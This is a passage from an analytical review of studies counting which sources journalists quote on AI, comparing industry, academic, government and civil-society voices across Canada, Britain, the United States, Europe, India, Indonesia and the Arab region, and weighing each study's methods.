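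It is also unclear whether working with companies gets academics into the news or the reverse. Press officers may promote the academics who work with their companies, but companies also like to hire academics who are already famous. One British journalist complained that "every academic in the field ends up working at DeepMind", Google's AI laboratory. If the study recorded only each scholar's affiliation in 2019, it may also have credited industry with mentions from before the scholar was hired.

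The results for women are even harder to interpret because only 18 of the 300 scholars were women. The ten in Britain received 1.4% of the mentions, but the eight in the United States received 11.4%. In the regression, American women had about four times as many mentions as comparable men. One or two well-known names among the eight could produce that result.

The researchers also asked some of the academics why they talk to reporters. Michael Wooldridge, then head of computer science at Oxford, had come to see commenting on AI as part of his role. Kate Devlin of King's College London wanted to correct myths. At least some independent academics were therefore willing to talk to reporters, although the study only included people who had agreed to an interview.

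### Yoshua Bengio in the Canadian press

Canada has two unusually famous AI scientists, Yoshua Bengio in Montreal and Geoffrey Hinton in Toronto, both pioneers of deep learning, the technique behind most current AI. Dandurand and colleagues used software to count mentions of names, rather than quotations, in *La Presse*, *Le Devoir*, the *Globe and Mail*, the *Toronto Star* and *Maclean's* from 2012 to 2021.

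| Name | Mentions | Articles |
|---|---|---|
| Yoshua Bengio | 491 | 344 |
| Geoffrey Hinton | 190 | 117 |
| The Terminator | 79 | not given |
| Stephen Hawking, physicist | 71 | 63 |
| Jean-François Gagné, entrepreneur | 65 | 32 |
| Joëlle Pineau, computer scientist | 48 | 30 |
| Yves Gingras, historian of science | 8 | 7 |

Hawking was the only critic of AI who appeared regularly. A film robot was mentioned about ten times as often as Gingras, who, according to one of the journalists, thought the media had been naive about AI.

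Bengio appears in 344 articles, fewer than 5% of the total. An earlier study by members of the same team found him in 93% of *La Presse*'s articles on AI. That study must have used a different set of articles, because 344 would be only about a tenth of the French-language articles in this one, even if all 344 were in French. The total also includes irrelevant articles, such as video game reviews and stories about an insurance company that uses the initials iA, so his share of the real AI coverage was higher, though probably nowhere near 93%.

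Dandurand and colleagues note that no critical AI researcher appeared more than 40 times. That alone doesn't show that critics were rarely mentioned overall, because a hundred critics with five mentions each would together have more mentions than Bengio. The interviews make it unlikely that many critics were each mentioned a few times, as several of the journalists said that they could have been more critical.

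Whether the Canadian press quoted critics of AI also depends on what counts as criticism. Bengio campaigned against autonomous weapons, and in March 2023 he signed an open letter asking for a six-month pause in developing the most powerful AI systems. Dandurand, McKelvey and Roberge (2023), in *News coverage of artificial intelligence reflects business and government hype*, a summary of their findings for general readers, treat that letter as more hype because it drew attention to a distant future and away from racism, disinformation and the exploitation of workers. Someone who worries mainly about losing control of AI would call Bengio one of its most prominent critics. The evidence suggests that the Canadian press lacked social scientists and people who doubted that the country needed so much AI.

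Its favourite experts had a stake in the answer. Bengio had co-founded a company, Element AI, with Gagné. Hinton advised Google, and Pineau split her time between McGill University and Facebook's AI laboratory in Montreal. Bengio, Hinton and Pineau had all held positions at an institute that distributed federal money for AI research.

### How one quotation leads to the next

A scientist who appears in one article becomes easier for the next reporter to find. That reporter may even copy the quotation, as some British journalists admitted doing. The scientist also gets better at giving quotes. A British reporter told the Reuters Institute that once you find somebody with "a plausible manner" who speaks well, you stick with them, perhaps for too long.

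A toy model called a Pólya urn shows how uneven quotation counts could become without any difference in merit. Two professors know equally much and have one quotation each. Every new reporter picks a past quotation at random and calls the professor who gave it. The first reporter is equally likely to call either professor, but the second calls the one who now has two of the three quotations with a probability of two-thirds. In the long run, every possible split is equally likely, so there is an even chance that one professor ends up with at least three-quarters of the quotations. Real reporters don't choose at random, but the model is a reason not to take a long list of press mentions as proof that somebody was the best person to ask, because the counts alone can't separate this kind of luck from a talent for explaining things.

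AI search tools may also influence whom reporters quote. *How Generative AI Redefines Personalization and Diversity in the Newsroom* (2026) reports a test of GPT-6, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3 on four research tasks, run on 31 October 2026. It describes how a system may fail to find a source, be unable to open it, miss the relevant passage or leave it out of the answer. If systems also favour people who already appear often in their training data, reporters may quote well-known scientists even more, adding another feedback loop. The four cases illustrate these failures, but the paper doesn't claim to show how common they are.

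### The case for asking the builders

One Canadian journalist asked Dandurand and colleagues who could be better placed to talk about AI than "the one who is actually making it". Developers know how their systems work and what went wrong in testing, which outsiders often can't find out. They also answer reporters promptly, and a reporter with six hours left can't use a sociologist's reply that comes days later, however good it is. Several of the scientists who dominate the coverage are very good at explaining difficult ideas, and the Reuters Institute's researchers said explicitly that their findings were not a criticism of these scientists.

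But the defence only justifies quoting builders on what they know from building AI. During the Covid-19 pandemic, Bengio gave a series of interviews to promote a contact-tracing app from Mila, the AI institute he founded, and in one of them he discussed how political leaders should win the public's trust. He may have been right, but his expertise in neural networks didn't qualify him to advise on public trust.

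Builders can also be wrong, or misleading, about their own products, and reporters who knew this have sometimes been slow to report it. A Quebec reporter recalled hearing for two years that local firms were transforming industry with AI. When an editor assigned three journalists to find examples, they found only trivial ones. One small firm said that its system had been in training for a year and was about to take over the production line. The reporter went to look and found that it wasn't ready, and when he called again in 2021, it still wasn't running. He had held the story back in the meantime, and when he published it, the failures came in the last section. Another journalist said that several reporters knew Element AI had no working product while its coverage was still favourable. The press turned more critical only after an American company, ServiceNow, bought the firm cheaply in late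 2020.

### Attempts to widen the circle

The easiest remedy is a better list of contacts. Dandurand and colleagues recommended that newsrooms diversify their sources and planned a database of Canadian social scientists who study AI, similar to *Women Also Know Stuff*, a website that helps people find women who are experts. The database would help a generalist with no contacts more than it would help the freelancer, who knew there were ethicists to call but wasn't sure of reaching one by the evening.

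Another approach is to train journalists. The Pulitzer Center's AI Spotlight Series, which Karen Hao helped create, trains thousands of them around the world to cover AI, according to her biography at the Heinrich Böll Foundation. Trained reporters should be quicker to see that a new app raises questions they should ask someone other than its maker, but the number trained does not show whom they went on to quote.

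A more expensive option is to pay for the reporters. The Tarbell fellowship places journalists, mostly at the start of their careers, in newsrooms to cover AI, and its fellows have worked at *Time*, Bloomberg, The Verge and the *Los Angeles Times*. This directly addresses the shortage of specialists, but it needs funders, and Semafor's *AI critics funded AI coverage at top newsrooms* reported in December 2025 that the programme's backers include people critical of AI. The fellows have complete editorial independence, as Semafor acknowledged. Semafor had itself briefly hosted a fellow, but ended the arrangement without publishing any of the fellow's work. Companies influence coverage through launches, press officers and access, so it seems odd to worry only about money from AI's critics. But a fellow could share the funders' priorities without any instruction, and might replace one narrow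 set of contacts with another.

Before-and-after counts of AI sources are hard to find for any of these efforts. The closest comparison is the much older campaign to get more women into the news, and it isn't encouraging. The Global Media Monitoring Project (2026) found that women made up one in four people in traditional news media in 2025, up nine percentage points in thirty years. UN Women's *Half the world only a quarter of the news* (2025) reports that the figure has hardly changed in the past fifteen. These figures cover all news and include people whom reporters mention but don't quote.

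Science news may be changing faster. MedBound Times' *New Research Shows Men Still Outnumber Women as Experts in Science News* describes an Australian study in which the proportion of women quoted was 45%, compared with 20% in earlier research, although men still appeared in 76% of the articles. The earlier studies may have used other outlets or methods, and the researchers didn't test what caused the rise. They found that male journalists were more likely to quote men and female journalists more likely to quote women, which suggests that changing who reports the news could change the sources more than a list of names would.

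One British outlet had begun logging the gender of its sources by 2019, when the Reuters Institute interviewed its technology journalist. The log was meant to make reporters aware of how often they went back to the same people. A newsroom could do the same for AI stories and also record each source's employer and any company ties. After a year, it would know whether a new source database or training course had changed whom its reporters quoted.

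## Who is quoted in the United States, Britain and Europe, and in worldwide counts

Researchers have counted the people quoted on AI in newspaper articles from Britain, the United States, Germany, France and Italy, and Carma, a media-monitoring firm, has done a single count across 45 markets. Excluding journalists, people from companies are the largest group in most of these counts. Their lead varies widely, partly because countries differ and partly because the researchers counted different things.

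### Britain before ChatGPT

In Britain, Brennen, Nielsen and Philip Howard counted the sources in 760 articles published by six mainstream outlets over eight months, and researchers in France and Germany both cite their count. Industry accounted for 33% of the unique sources, nearly twice academia's share, which the Reuters Institute put at around 17%. Industry's share was also six times government's, which implies that government accounted for between 5% and 6%. The remaining 45% or so came from outside these three groups.

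The people quoted from companies were mostly chief executives and other senior managers, according to the Reuters Institute's press release. The argument that developers know their own systems is weaker for them, since a chief executive may know the business better than the software.

Part of industry's lead comes from the company news that made up nearly 60% of the articles, on subjects as varied as running shoes, sex robots and brain preservation. A reporter writing a short item about AI in a running shoe will call the shoe company and may not call anyone else. Right-leaning outlets stressed economics and geopolitics, while left-leaning ones stressed discrimination, biased algorithms and privacy, so they presumably called different people.

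These figures date from 2018, and a later British count with the same outlets and rules is hard to find. In the closest study, the conference paper *Media Systems and the Representation of Interest Groups in AI Policy Debates*, García-García analysed 31,277 articles published between 2018 and 2024 by eight newspapers in Britain, the United States, Italy and Spain. He found that the British and American newspapers gave a more balanced and diverse picture of the groups with a stake in AI policy than the Italian and Spanish ones.

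That result is weak evidence of who is quoted. *Supplementary Materials for 'Echoes of influence'*, by García-García, Chaqués-Bonafont and Fernández-i-Marín (2026), includes the instructions given to a language model, which had to list every organisation an article mentions and record "Italy's prime minister" as "Italy". A company that a newspaper attacks therefore counts as much as one whose boss it quotes. Britain's press could be more varied than Italy's by this measure and still quote companies more than any other kind of source.

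### The *New York Times* in early 2024

The clearest American figures from after ChatGPT's release come from a single newspaper. In *Interrogating Mainstream Reporting on Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Hanna Barakat of The Maybe, a firm that studies the politics of technology, analysed a sample of *New York Times* articles from January to March 2024. People who worked in the commercial technology industry made up 61% of those mentioned in the articles and 67% of those quoted. The shares for civil society were 3.5% and 6%, according to The Maybe's page for the study, *Selective Perspectives*.

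By subtraction, government, universities and everybody else made up 35.5% of the people mentioned but only 27% of the people quoted, a gap she doesn't discuss. The likely reason, as in Zai and colleagues' software count, is that reporters often mention politicians without quoting them.

Barakat's summaries don't state how many articles she analysed, so it is hard to tell how much a few big stories affected the shares. Her three-month period was also short, and it included the start of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI at the end of February. She names Musk and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, as people the paper covered frequently. The *Times* would have quoted both men about the lawsuit even if it had never asked a company for advice about AI, and a count of quotations doesn't distinguish people involved in the news from people who explain it.

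In her reading, the "experts" the *Times* quoted on what a technology could do usually came from the industry. Academics and campaigners appeared less often, and the newspaper mostly presented them as sceptics, whatever they were arguing. One article called a professor at the University of California, Berkeley an "outside expert", but none of her examples called a company's engineer an inside expert. Another article reported a warning from "civil society groups and academics" that the race with China could hurt efforts to regulate AI, but the sentence named none of them.

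Reporters use the word "outside" to tell readers that somebody has no stake in the product, so it can be a compliment as well as the demotion she takes it for. The unnamed groups are better evidence for her case. Readers learn that somebody objects, but not who they are or what they would do instead, and a reporter would probably not treat Google's side of the argument that way.

Barakat's example of a lawsuit shows that being quoted may give a source little influence over an article. Musk's company X had sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate, which researches hate speech on social media, and a judge dismissed the case. The *Times* quoted the centre's chief executive, Imran Ahmed, on its right to do research. The article then turned to Musk's other lawsuits, but Barakat would have liked it to cover the growing limits on researchers' access to platforms. A tally of sources would still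 count Ahmed fully as a civil society voice.

In an older American study, Chuan and colleagues (2019) analysed 399 newspaper articles on AI and found business sources in 64.7% of them, researchers in 29.1%, and other experts, such as scholars of ethics, in 23.6%. The business figure is close to Barakat's 67% only by coincidence, because hers is a share of people and theirs is a share of articles. Business makes up about 55% of the combined appearances of Chuan's three groups (258, 116 and 94), and that total leaves out politicians and everyone else.

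### Professors level with executives in Germany

The main exception to industry's lead comes from Germany. Lüders, Promies and colleagues (2026), in *Who dominates the discourse on text-generative artificial intelligence?*, studied 905 articles that ten German newspapers and magazines published between November 2022 and April 2024. Software picked out 10,422 names, from which the researchers removed companies, AI models and anyone the articles never quoted, directly or indirectly. They classified the remaining people by hand. Scientists and entrepreneurs were the two largest groups and nearly equal in size. Earlier studies, including one by Fischer and Puschmann (2021), had found entrepreneurs ahead.

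The topic may account for some of the difference. Lüders and colleagues kept only articles about systems that generate text and dropped those solely about robots, medical AI or image generators. Stories about ChatGPT in those months were often about homework and exams, and reporters covering those subjects are likely to call a university.

Their method also lowers industry's share. Because they removed company names, "Microsoft announced" produces no speaker, even though it puts a company's view in the news. They also coded scientists by whether their research was independent or tied to an organisation with its own interests, so some of the people counted as scientists may work with or for companies. Barakat would presumably have counted a Google researcher as industry.

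Lüders and colleagues didn't stop at employers. They also sorted the speakers by what they know about language models:

- *Performative* experts can build the systems. Blake Lemoine, a software engineer who worked on Google's LaMDA model, is their example.
- *Epistemic* experts study how the systems work and where they fail, like Kristian Kersting, a professor of AI in Darmstadt.
- *Evaluating* experts assess the consequences. They include lawyers, ethicists and psychologists, such as Sandra Wachter of the Oxford Internet Institute.

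Politicians are a separate category, as are "people concerned", who speak from experience. This second group includes pupils who use ChatGPT for homework and professors who only describe using it to write papers.

The balance disappears when speakers are sorted this way. Most of the speakers with expertise in language models knew how to build them, often at AI companies, and the researchers found a shortage of independent people explaining how the technology works. A newspaper can therefore quote as many scientists as executives without quoting anyone who can check the executives' claims. This is the most useful result in the European research because a table of employers would miss it. However, it depends on coders' judgments of the general drift of what each person said, and the sample lacks two of the most influential national papers, *Süddeutsche Zeitung* and *Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung*.

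### The state and its critics in France

Panos Tsimpoukis (2025), in *Contesting dominant AI narratives on an industry-shaped ground*, studied the French discussion of AI in nine national newspapers and on X and Facebook from 2012 to 2022, ending just before ChatGPT. He collected 13,795 newspaper articles. He used software to extract the names of people and organisations and mapped the ones that often appeared together, but did not count quotations.

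The map for 2016 to 2019 has four large clusters: American and Chinese technology companies and their bosses; the French government and the European Union; carmakers; and the defence, aerospace and security industries. Tsimpoukis concludes that industry and government "monopolise the discourse on AI", but the map can't support that claim because it shows names whether or not they were quoted. It also includes only names that appeared together more than 30 times, so a dozen sociologists with ten appearances each would not appear on it. And half of the articles come from two business dailies, *Les Échos* and *La Tribune*, whose readers expect to hear about companies.

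The French government's prominence is harder to explain away. President Emmanuel Macron announced a national AI strategy in 2018, and within days the mathematician and politician Cédric Villani published a report on what AI would mean for the economy and society. Newspaper coverage that year was the highest since the current wave of interest began. Between 2016 and 2019, storylines about government announcements, AI conferences and support for start-ups made up 22.55% of the press material, compared with 18% for the international economy and the technology giants. Ministers also supplied many of the events that reporters wrote about in France, whereas in Britain most came from companies.

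In the press map for 2016 to 2019, rival voices form one small cluster of the Communist newspaper *L'Humanité*, the Communist Party, the trade union CGT and the national ethics committee. They became more frequent once there was a specific machine to object to. When the city of Nice tested facial recognition at its carnival in 2019, *Libération* quoted two opposition politicians, one of whom complained that citizens had no control over the technology. Both critics were elected officials, which fits Bennett's indexing hypothesis fairly well. Reporters could quote an objection to AI because politicians were already arguing about it.

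After 2020, the French newspapers' coverage diverged. *L'Humanité*, *Libération*, *Le Monde* and *La Croix* shared a vocabulary of facial recognition, freedoms and regulation, while *Les Échos*, *Le Figaro* and *La Tribune* wrote more about the economy, innovation and national policy. The British outlets had divided in a similar way in 2018.

Social media gave critics of AI more room, but the French people who challenged companies and ministers most freely there were often not people newspapers should have quoted. Tsimpoukis grouped X users by whom they retweeted. Between 2020 and 2022, think tanks and digital specialists made up 40.14% of these users, a cluster of far-right and conspiracy accounts 4.36%, and left-leaning critics of technology 1.71%. The left-leaning group posted about Google's dismissal of the AI ethics researcher Timnit Gebru. The far-right cluster promoted an app that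 claimed to predict elections with AI, and linked AI to vaccines. On Facebook, left-wing pages were unusually active in discussions of ethics and automation, although Tsimpoukis calls his evidence on who was posting there only indicative. Conspiracy theories took up 9.38% of the Facebook material from 2020 to 2022, and cryptocurrency and automated trading 18.11%.

### Italy and Sweden

In *Media representation of AI in Italy*, the Italian campaigners Laura Carrer and Fabio Chiusi (2026) analysed 563 articles from the print editions of *Corriere della Sera*, *Il Sole 24 Ore*, *La Repubblica* and *Il Giornale* between May and mid-August 2024. They report that the papers favoured economic and technological elites, especially the big technology companies. Civil society voices with more radical opinions were absent, as were people harmed by AI systems. Articles about businesses usually took the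 point of view of managers rather than workers.

The European Union formally adopted its AI Act in May 2024, and Carrer and Chiusi chose their dates to capture the debate over it, but they found hardly any. The newspapers mostly treated the law as background or as an obstacle to innovation, while the experts they cited kept calling for "rules" as if none existed. One possible explanation for the lack of debate is indexing, since the politicians had finished arguing by then.

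This is weaker evidence than the German or British counts, because the publisher, the Hermes Center, campaigns on digital rights and the main findings are descriptions without percentages. "Complete absence" is a strong result, though, and easy to disprove, since even one of the 563 articles quoting a digital rights group at length would undermine it.

*Setting the AI Agenda* (2024), which covers the Swedish debate in the ChatGPT era, finds that academics wrote 31 of 74 articles, more than people from industry, politicians or representatives of non-governmental organisations. The numbers are small enough for one person to affect the result, and a single mathematician wrote four of the articles. Academics may do so much better here than in counts of quotations because they choose the subject and the deadline when they write their own articles, while both tend to favour companies when a reporter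 is seeking comment. Sweden could also simply be different.

### The worldwide count for 2026

The only recent count that covers many countries is commercial. Jennifer Sanchis (2026), in *Perceptions of AI*, reports Carma's analysis of 6,006 articles from 500 leading outlets in 45 markets, published between January and June 2026. One chart divides the "top commentator groups" like this:

| Group | Share of commentators |
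|---|---|
| Chief executives | 30% |
| Other senior executives | 25% |
| Regulators | 22% |
| Academics | 14% |
| NGOs and think tanks | 3% |
| Creators | 3% |
| Journalists | 2% |
| Unions | 1% |

Sanchis writes in her summary that chief executives made up "almost half of all commentator voices", but in her chart they make up 30%, or 55% with other senior executives included. The chart is the better source because its shares add up to 100% and she doesn't explain how she got the figure in the summary.

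The title suggests that Carma compared only the largest groups, so the shares may leave other speakers out. There is no obvious place for customers, patients or workers outside a union, or for heads of state and religious leaders, although Sanchis discusses an article on AI by Argentina's president, Javier Milei, and warnings from Pope Leo XIV. The executives come from all kinds of business, including banks such as HSBC and Barclays, so 55% is not the AI industry's share. The head of a charity, like Ahmed, could be counted under either chief executives or NGOs.

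Another chart ranks ten "leading voices", all of whom run companies. Musk has 30%, Altman 28%, Dario Amodei of Anthropic 17% and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia 10%. Mark Zuckerberg, Satya Nadella, Demis Hassabis, Andy Jassy, Tim Cook and Arthur Mensch share the remaining 15%. The ten shares add up to 100%, so Musk's 30% is his share of the attention these ten people received, not of the attention all voices on AI received. The chart doesn't show whether a scientist such as Geoffrey Hinton came close to Mensch, who is last with 1%. Musk's AI company, xAI, had only 6% of the coverage of AI companies, against 21% for OpenAI, so reporters were evidently writing about him mostly for other reasons.

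Carma sells media analysis to companies and addresses its advice to their communications staff. That is no reason to think it inflates the share of executives, but Sanchis doesn't explain how the firm chose its articles, defined a commentator or checked its coding. The sample averages 12 articles per outlet over six months. A leading newspaper probably published that many on AI in a week, so how the firm selected them matters a lot.

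Comparisons with the year before are also uncertain. Carma's *Hype, hope or harm?* drew on 12,000 articles from 37 markets over the whole of 2025, so the mix of countries changed between the two reports. Anthropic's rise from 4% to 17% of company coverage is probably real, because it is large and followed a public dispute with the American government. The new markets alone could explain OpenAI's fall from 22% to 21%.

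### Which comparisons are legitimate

| Study | Articles | Published | What the researchers counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brennen and Nielsen | 760, six British outlets | eight months, 2018 | unique sources | industry 33%, academia about 17% |
| Chuan and colleagues | 399, American newspapers | before 2020 | articles with such a source | business 64.7%, researchers 29.1% |
| Tsimpoukis | 13,795, nine French papers | 2012 to mid-2022 | names that appear together | companies and government |
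| García-García | 31,277, eight papers in four countries | 2018 to 2024 | organisations mentioned | more diverse in Britain and the US |
| Lüders and colleagues | 905, ten German papers | November 2022 to April 2024 | people quoted | scientists and entrepreneurs nearly level |
| *Setting the AI Agenda* | 74, Sweden | ChatGPT era | authors | academics 42% |
| Barakat | sample from the *New York Times* | January to March 2024 | people quoted | technology industry 67%, civil society 6% |
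| Carrer and Chiusi | 563, four Italian papers | May to August 2024 | who is represented | economic and technological elites |
| Sanchis | 6,006, 45 markets | January to June 2026 | "commentators" | executives 55%, academics 14% |

The percentages for industry (33% in 2018, 67% in 2024 and 55% in 2026) don't show a trend, because they were counted in different ways. Britain's 33% is a share of all sources, including the 40% or more who were not from industry, academia or government, while Carma's 55% is a share of eight chosen groups. The 67% comes from one newspaper in the country where most of the leading AI companies have their headquarters. Showing a trend would require applying one set of rules to the same outlets in different years.

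Ratios are somewhat easier to compare across studies than percentages, because the number of company voices for each academic doesn't change when a researcher adds journalists to the total or leaves out politicians. The ratio was about one in Germany, a little over one in Zai and colleagues' hand count, nearly two in Britain and just over two in Chuan's American articles. In the *Times* it was at least two and a half, since academics made up at most the 27% that didn't come from industry or civil society. In Carma's count it was almost four. The ratio still depends on who counts as a company voice, and Carma's would be close to two if only chief executives counted.

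The German papers and the *Times* offer the fairest comparison between countries, because both sets of researchers counted people whom journalists quoted, and their periods overlap. Industry had a clear lead in the *Times* and none in the German papers, even though Barakat's category covers only technology companies and the German one covers business in general. Some of the gap must come from the German study's restriction to text generators and its removal of company names. The rest may reflect a real difference, since OpenAI and Google are domestic companies for American reporters, who can reach them more easily than German reporters can.

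Comparing groups within a single study is safer, because the same rules apply to every source. Industry leads academia in every count of sources here except the German one, where they tie, and Zai and colleagues' software count, which is a poor guide to who speaks. Government's position varies much more between studies. It had a twentieth of the sources in Britain but was prominent in France, and regulators outnumbered academics in Carma's coverage.

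Civil society had a small share of the people quoted in every count that measured it. It made up 6% of the people quoted in the *Times*, and NGOs, think tanks and unions together made up 4% of Carma's commentators. Unions alone made up 1%, although job losses were the most common specific objection to AI in the coverage that Carma analysed, at 13% of all objections, and 11% of the coverage of chief executives on AI dealt with layoffs.

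## Who is quoted in India and other developing countries

Nobody seems to have published a count of the people Indian journalists quote on AI, in any language. Sanguinetti (2025), in *The coverage of AI in the news media*, reviewed 55 peer-reviewed studies and listed the countries outside the United States and Britain that researchers had studied individually. His list includes Chile, Denmark and Turkey but not India. He searched two academic databases in March 2025, using English search terms, and left out theses, books and conference papers, so he could have missed a thesis in Hindi, and someone may have published a count since. For now, claims about who is quoted on AI in India rest on studies that measured something else or on observers' impressions.

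The closest academic work compares storylines. In *AI anxiety?*, Wang, Downey and Yang analysed nine newspapers in Britain, China and India from 2011 to 2022 using topic modelling, in which software groups words that tend to appear together. They found both hopeful and fearful stories about AI and concluded that each country's debate reflects its own priorities. Sanguinetti summarises the Indian and Chinese coverage as more confident and more interested in economic opportunity, and the British coverage as more worried. *Mapping the sociotechnical imaginaries of generative AI*, which adds American newspapers, found that this split persists for generative AI, with Indian and Chinese newspapers emphasising growth and technological leadership and British and American ones emphasising lost jobs and misinformation.

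Tone alone doesn't show whether Indian reporters rely on people who sell AI. American coverage was more positive when only developers or vendors discussed their own tools, but a minister who promises growth sounds just as hopeful as a vendor, and a doctor in a district with too few radiologists might too.

In *Artificial Intelligence Narratives* (2024), Global Voices, an international network of writers and activists, followed India's argument over deepfakes. It began in November 2023, when a deepfake video of the actor Rashmika Mandanna spread on social media. The government presented itself as making the internet safe, while the Internet Freedom Foundation, a digital rights group, called the response confused and reactive. Once attention turned to elections, the government blamed "anti-national actors", the makers of deepfakes and the platforms that hosted them, while the foundation argued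 for more than bans and takedowns. The competing claims came from ministers and campaigners, and technology companies were among the accused. The researchers did not count how often newspapers quoted each side.

### What shapes sourcing in India

The Reuters Institute's *India* (2025) describes media ownership as concentrated among a few wealthy tycoons, most of whom support Prime Minister Narendra Modi. Critical journalists and outlets often face harassment or legal challenges. In February 2025, the central government blocked the website of Vikatan, a Tamil news outlet, after it published a cartoon critical of Modi. Early that year, tax authorities cancelled the non-profit status of The Reporters' Collective, an investigative newsroom. Neither case concerned AI, but Modi personally promotes AI, and reporters have the same reasons to be cautious about quoting critics of the government's AI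 plans as they do on any other subject. How often that caution changes a story about AI is unknown.

Conditions have worsened since. India now ranks 157th of 180 countries in the Reporters Without Borders press freedom index, six places lower than a year earlier, according to the newer edition of the Reuters Institute's *India*. In March 2026, police in Delhi sealed the office of United News of India, one of the country's oldest news agencies, on the day a court cancelled its land allotment. Dozens of newspapers can carry a quote from a speaker chosen by one agency reporter. If domestic agencies weaken, papers without their own technology reporters may take more of their AI news from foreign agencies. This is a guess, because measurements of how much Indian AI coverage comes from foreign agencies are hard to find, as are counts of the speakers quoted.

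Among domestic speakers, ministers and technology-service companies have obvious advantages. Reporters have to cover ministers' announcements. Companies such as Tata Consultancy Services and Infosys employ many of the programmers whose work AI is changing and also sell AI projects to clients, so they know the subject and have a stake in it. Heads of other businesses are quoted too. In April 2026, ThePrint's *Artificial intelligence* page listed a story on how Indian chief executives disagree about the future of work. Nithin Kamath of the stockbroker Zerodha promised not to lay anyone off because of AI, while Sridhar Vembu of the software company Zoho recommended alternatives such as caregiving. Nobody has shown whether such stories are typical.

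Most research on India misses most of its news. The Reuters Institute's *Alarm bells are ringing in my brain* reports that India has 780 languages and notes that the institute's own survey covers mainly English speakers who follow news online. Even among them, 18% read the Hindi newspaper *Dainik Bhaskar* in print in the 2025 survey. Allaham and colleagues, who provide some of the few available figures on AI risks in Indian news, also used only articles in English. English-language business papers serve people who own, manage or invest in companies, so I expect them to quote a higher share of executives than a Hindi daily, though the Hindi daily might quote more ministers.

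In the 2026 survey, 58% of the English-speaking sample used YouTube for news, and creators with millions of subscribers now interview executives and politicians. The government plans to train 15,000 creators and media professionals in AI through partnerships with Google and its subsidiary YouTube. Many of them may therefore first learn about AI from a company they will later cover.

### The New Delhi summit

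India hosted an international AI summit in February 2026, with tens of thousands of delegates. *India's AI governance push takes center stage at summit* (Krishnan, 2026) lists Sam Altman, Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind among the guests. Reporters had ministers, foreign executives, campaigners and academics in one city for a week, so the event would be a good test of whom they choose to quote.

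The only assessment of the newspapers themselves comes from a columnist. Sharma (2026), in *Media can’t kill India’s colonial mindset if it bows before VIPs*, writes that photographs of Modi inaugurating the meeting filled the front pages, and blames a "VIP culture" in which powerful people get uncritical coverage. She thinks the coverage is more revealing than any study or survey. A survey would still help, because a prime minister is most likely to appear on the front page and the inside pages may have quoted other people. One person could check that week's papers in a few days.

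There is better evidence about who appeared at India's AI Impact Summit than about who is quoted in the press. The Global Network Initiative's *Multistakeholder Promises and Power Gaps in Global AI Summits* reports that the organisers kept civil society out on the day of Modi's speech, when heads of state and senior executives attended. The initiative, whose members include technology companies as well as rights groups, says the lasting image of the week was Modi holding hands with mostly American technology bosses, all men. Tech Policy Press' *India's AI Summit Could Prove to Be New Delhi's Lost Opportunity* draws on the Internet Freedom Foundation's analysis of the programme to describe a heavily industry-driven agenda. A rough keyword check in Tech Policy Press' *India's AI Impact Summit Promises Little More Than Spectacle* found "innovation" and "growth" throughout the agenda, while "surveillance",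 "discrimination" and "caste" were mostly missing from the titles of the main sessions.

Those who did speak covered a fairly narrow range of subjects. GIGA (2026), a German research institute for area studies, observed that the most prominent voices talked often about skills and opportunity and less about protecting workers or compensating people whom AI systems fail. A reporter who quoted only the main stage would have unintentionally reproduced that balance, much as Bennett's indexing hypothesis predicts. But critics were in Delhi too, and several of these complaints come from them, so a reporter could have found other views.

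### Richer and poorer countries compared

The largest comparison is *Global news media coverage of artificial intelligence* (2025), in which Ittefaq and colleagues analysed 38,787 newspaper articles from 12 countries, dated between 2010 and 2023. According to Longterm Wiki, an online reference site, they combined topic modelling with sentiment analysis, which scores the tone of the wording. They identified nine frames, of which business and economic effects was the most common. Sanguinetti reports that newspapers in the Global North (the richer countries) were more negative and connected AI with regulation, ethics and employment, while those in the Global South more often presented it as an innovation that could solve problems, for instance in health. Ittefaq and colleagues attribute this to different journalistic cultures, with more concern for individual privacy in Western media and for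 collective development in Southeast Asia.

Bárbara Mota's study is smaller but its coverage ends a year later. Freie Universität Berlin's *Weapon, wonder or both?* (2026) summarises her analysis of 6,829 articles published between 2010 and 2024 in twelve major newspapers, six from each region. She also used topic modelling and sentiment analysis, and found that the two regions covered AI in fundamentally different ways. Southern papers placed more hope in it as a way to catch up economically and depend less on foreign technology. Coverage of AI and politics more than sextupled in the two years after ChatGPT's release, and the rivalry between China and the United States became one of its main themes.

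Neither study counted speakers. Suppose three newspapers each report that AI will help rural clinics detect tuberculosis. One quotes the health minister, another a Google manager and the third a nurse who has used the software. The vocabulary will be almost the same, so a topic model will probably put all three articles under health, and each will get a positive sentiment score. Differences in storylines between regions therefore don't show who is quoted. Averaging six newspapers also hides differences within a region. The University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama* describes a comparison of the *New York Times*, the Dutch *De Volkskrant* and Brazil's *Folha de S.Paulo*, which found a more critical approach across the three than earlier research had assumed.

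### Counts from Indonesia, the Arab region and Africa

The best substitute for the missing Indian figures comes from Indonesia. *Concentrated, Corporate, and Camouflaged* (Tuasikal, 2024), which is modelled on the British study by Brennen and Nielsen, classifies the 1,025 sources in 777 articles that five free news sites published between January and June 2024.

| Source | Britain, 2018 | Indonesia, 2024 |
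|---|---|---|
| Business | 33% | 55.6% |
| Government | 5–6% | 16.4% |
| Academics | about 17% | 13% |
| Everyone else | about 45% | 15% |

Academics have similar shares in the two countries. The main difference is in people outside business, government and universities, who made up nearly half of the British sources and less than a sixth of the Indonesian ones. Some of this could be because ChatGPT came out between the two studies and company launches multiplied. The studies also covered different outlets.

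Indonesian articles also seem to have had few sources. If Tuasikal counted a source once for every article it appeared in, the average was 1.3 per article, and at least a third of the articles had no second source to question the first. He concludes that promotional messages were passing as journalism. The AI industry itself was the subject of 58.9% of the articles, while 23.5% were about AI's effects on society and work.

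In the Arab region, *News, Society, and Democracy* (2025), a conference paper, compares AI coverage by BBC Arabic, Al Jazeera, CNBC's Arabic service and DW's Arabic service between 30 April and 30 October 2023. Industry and business sources were cited most, especially by Al Jazeera and CNBC. DW and the BBC accounted for most citations of AI scientists and research institutions, and the BBC cited government, citizens and academics more than the others did. The summary gives no percentages. Because the BBC and DW are European public broadcasters, their choice of sources may reflect newsrooms in London and Bonn more than those in Cairo or Amman. Middle East AI News' *Global AI coverage is optimistic, but audiences more cautious* reports that Carma found coverage in the Middle East and North Africa presenting AI as a chance for development. Carma also found that chief executives were the most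 visible commentators, but that result covers all 37 markets together.

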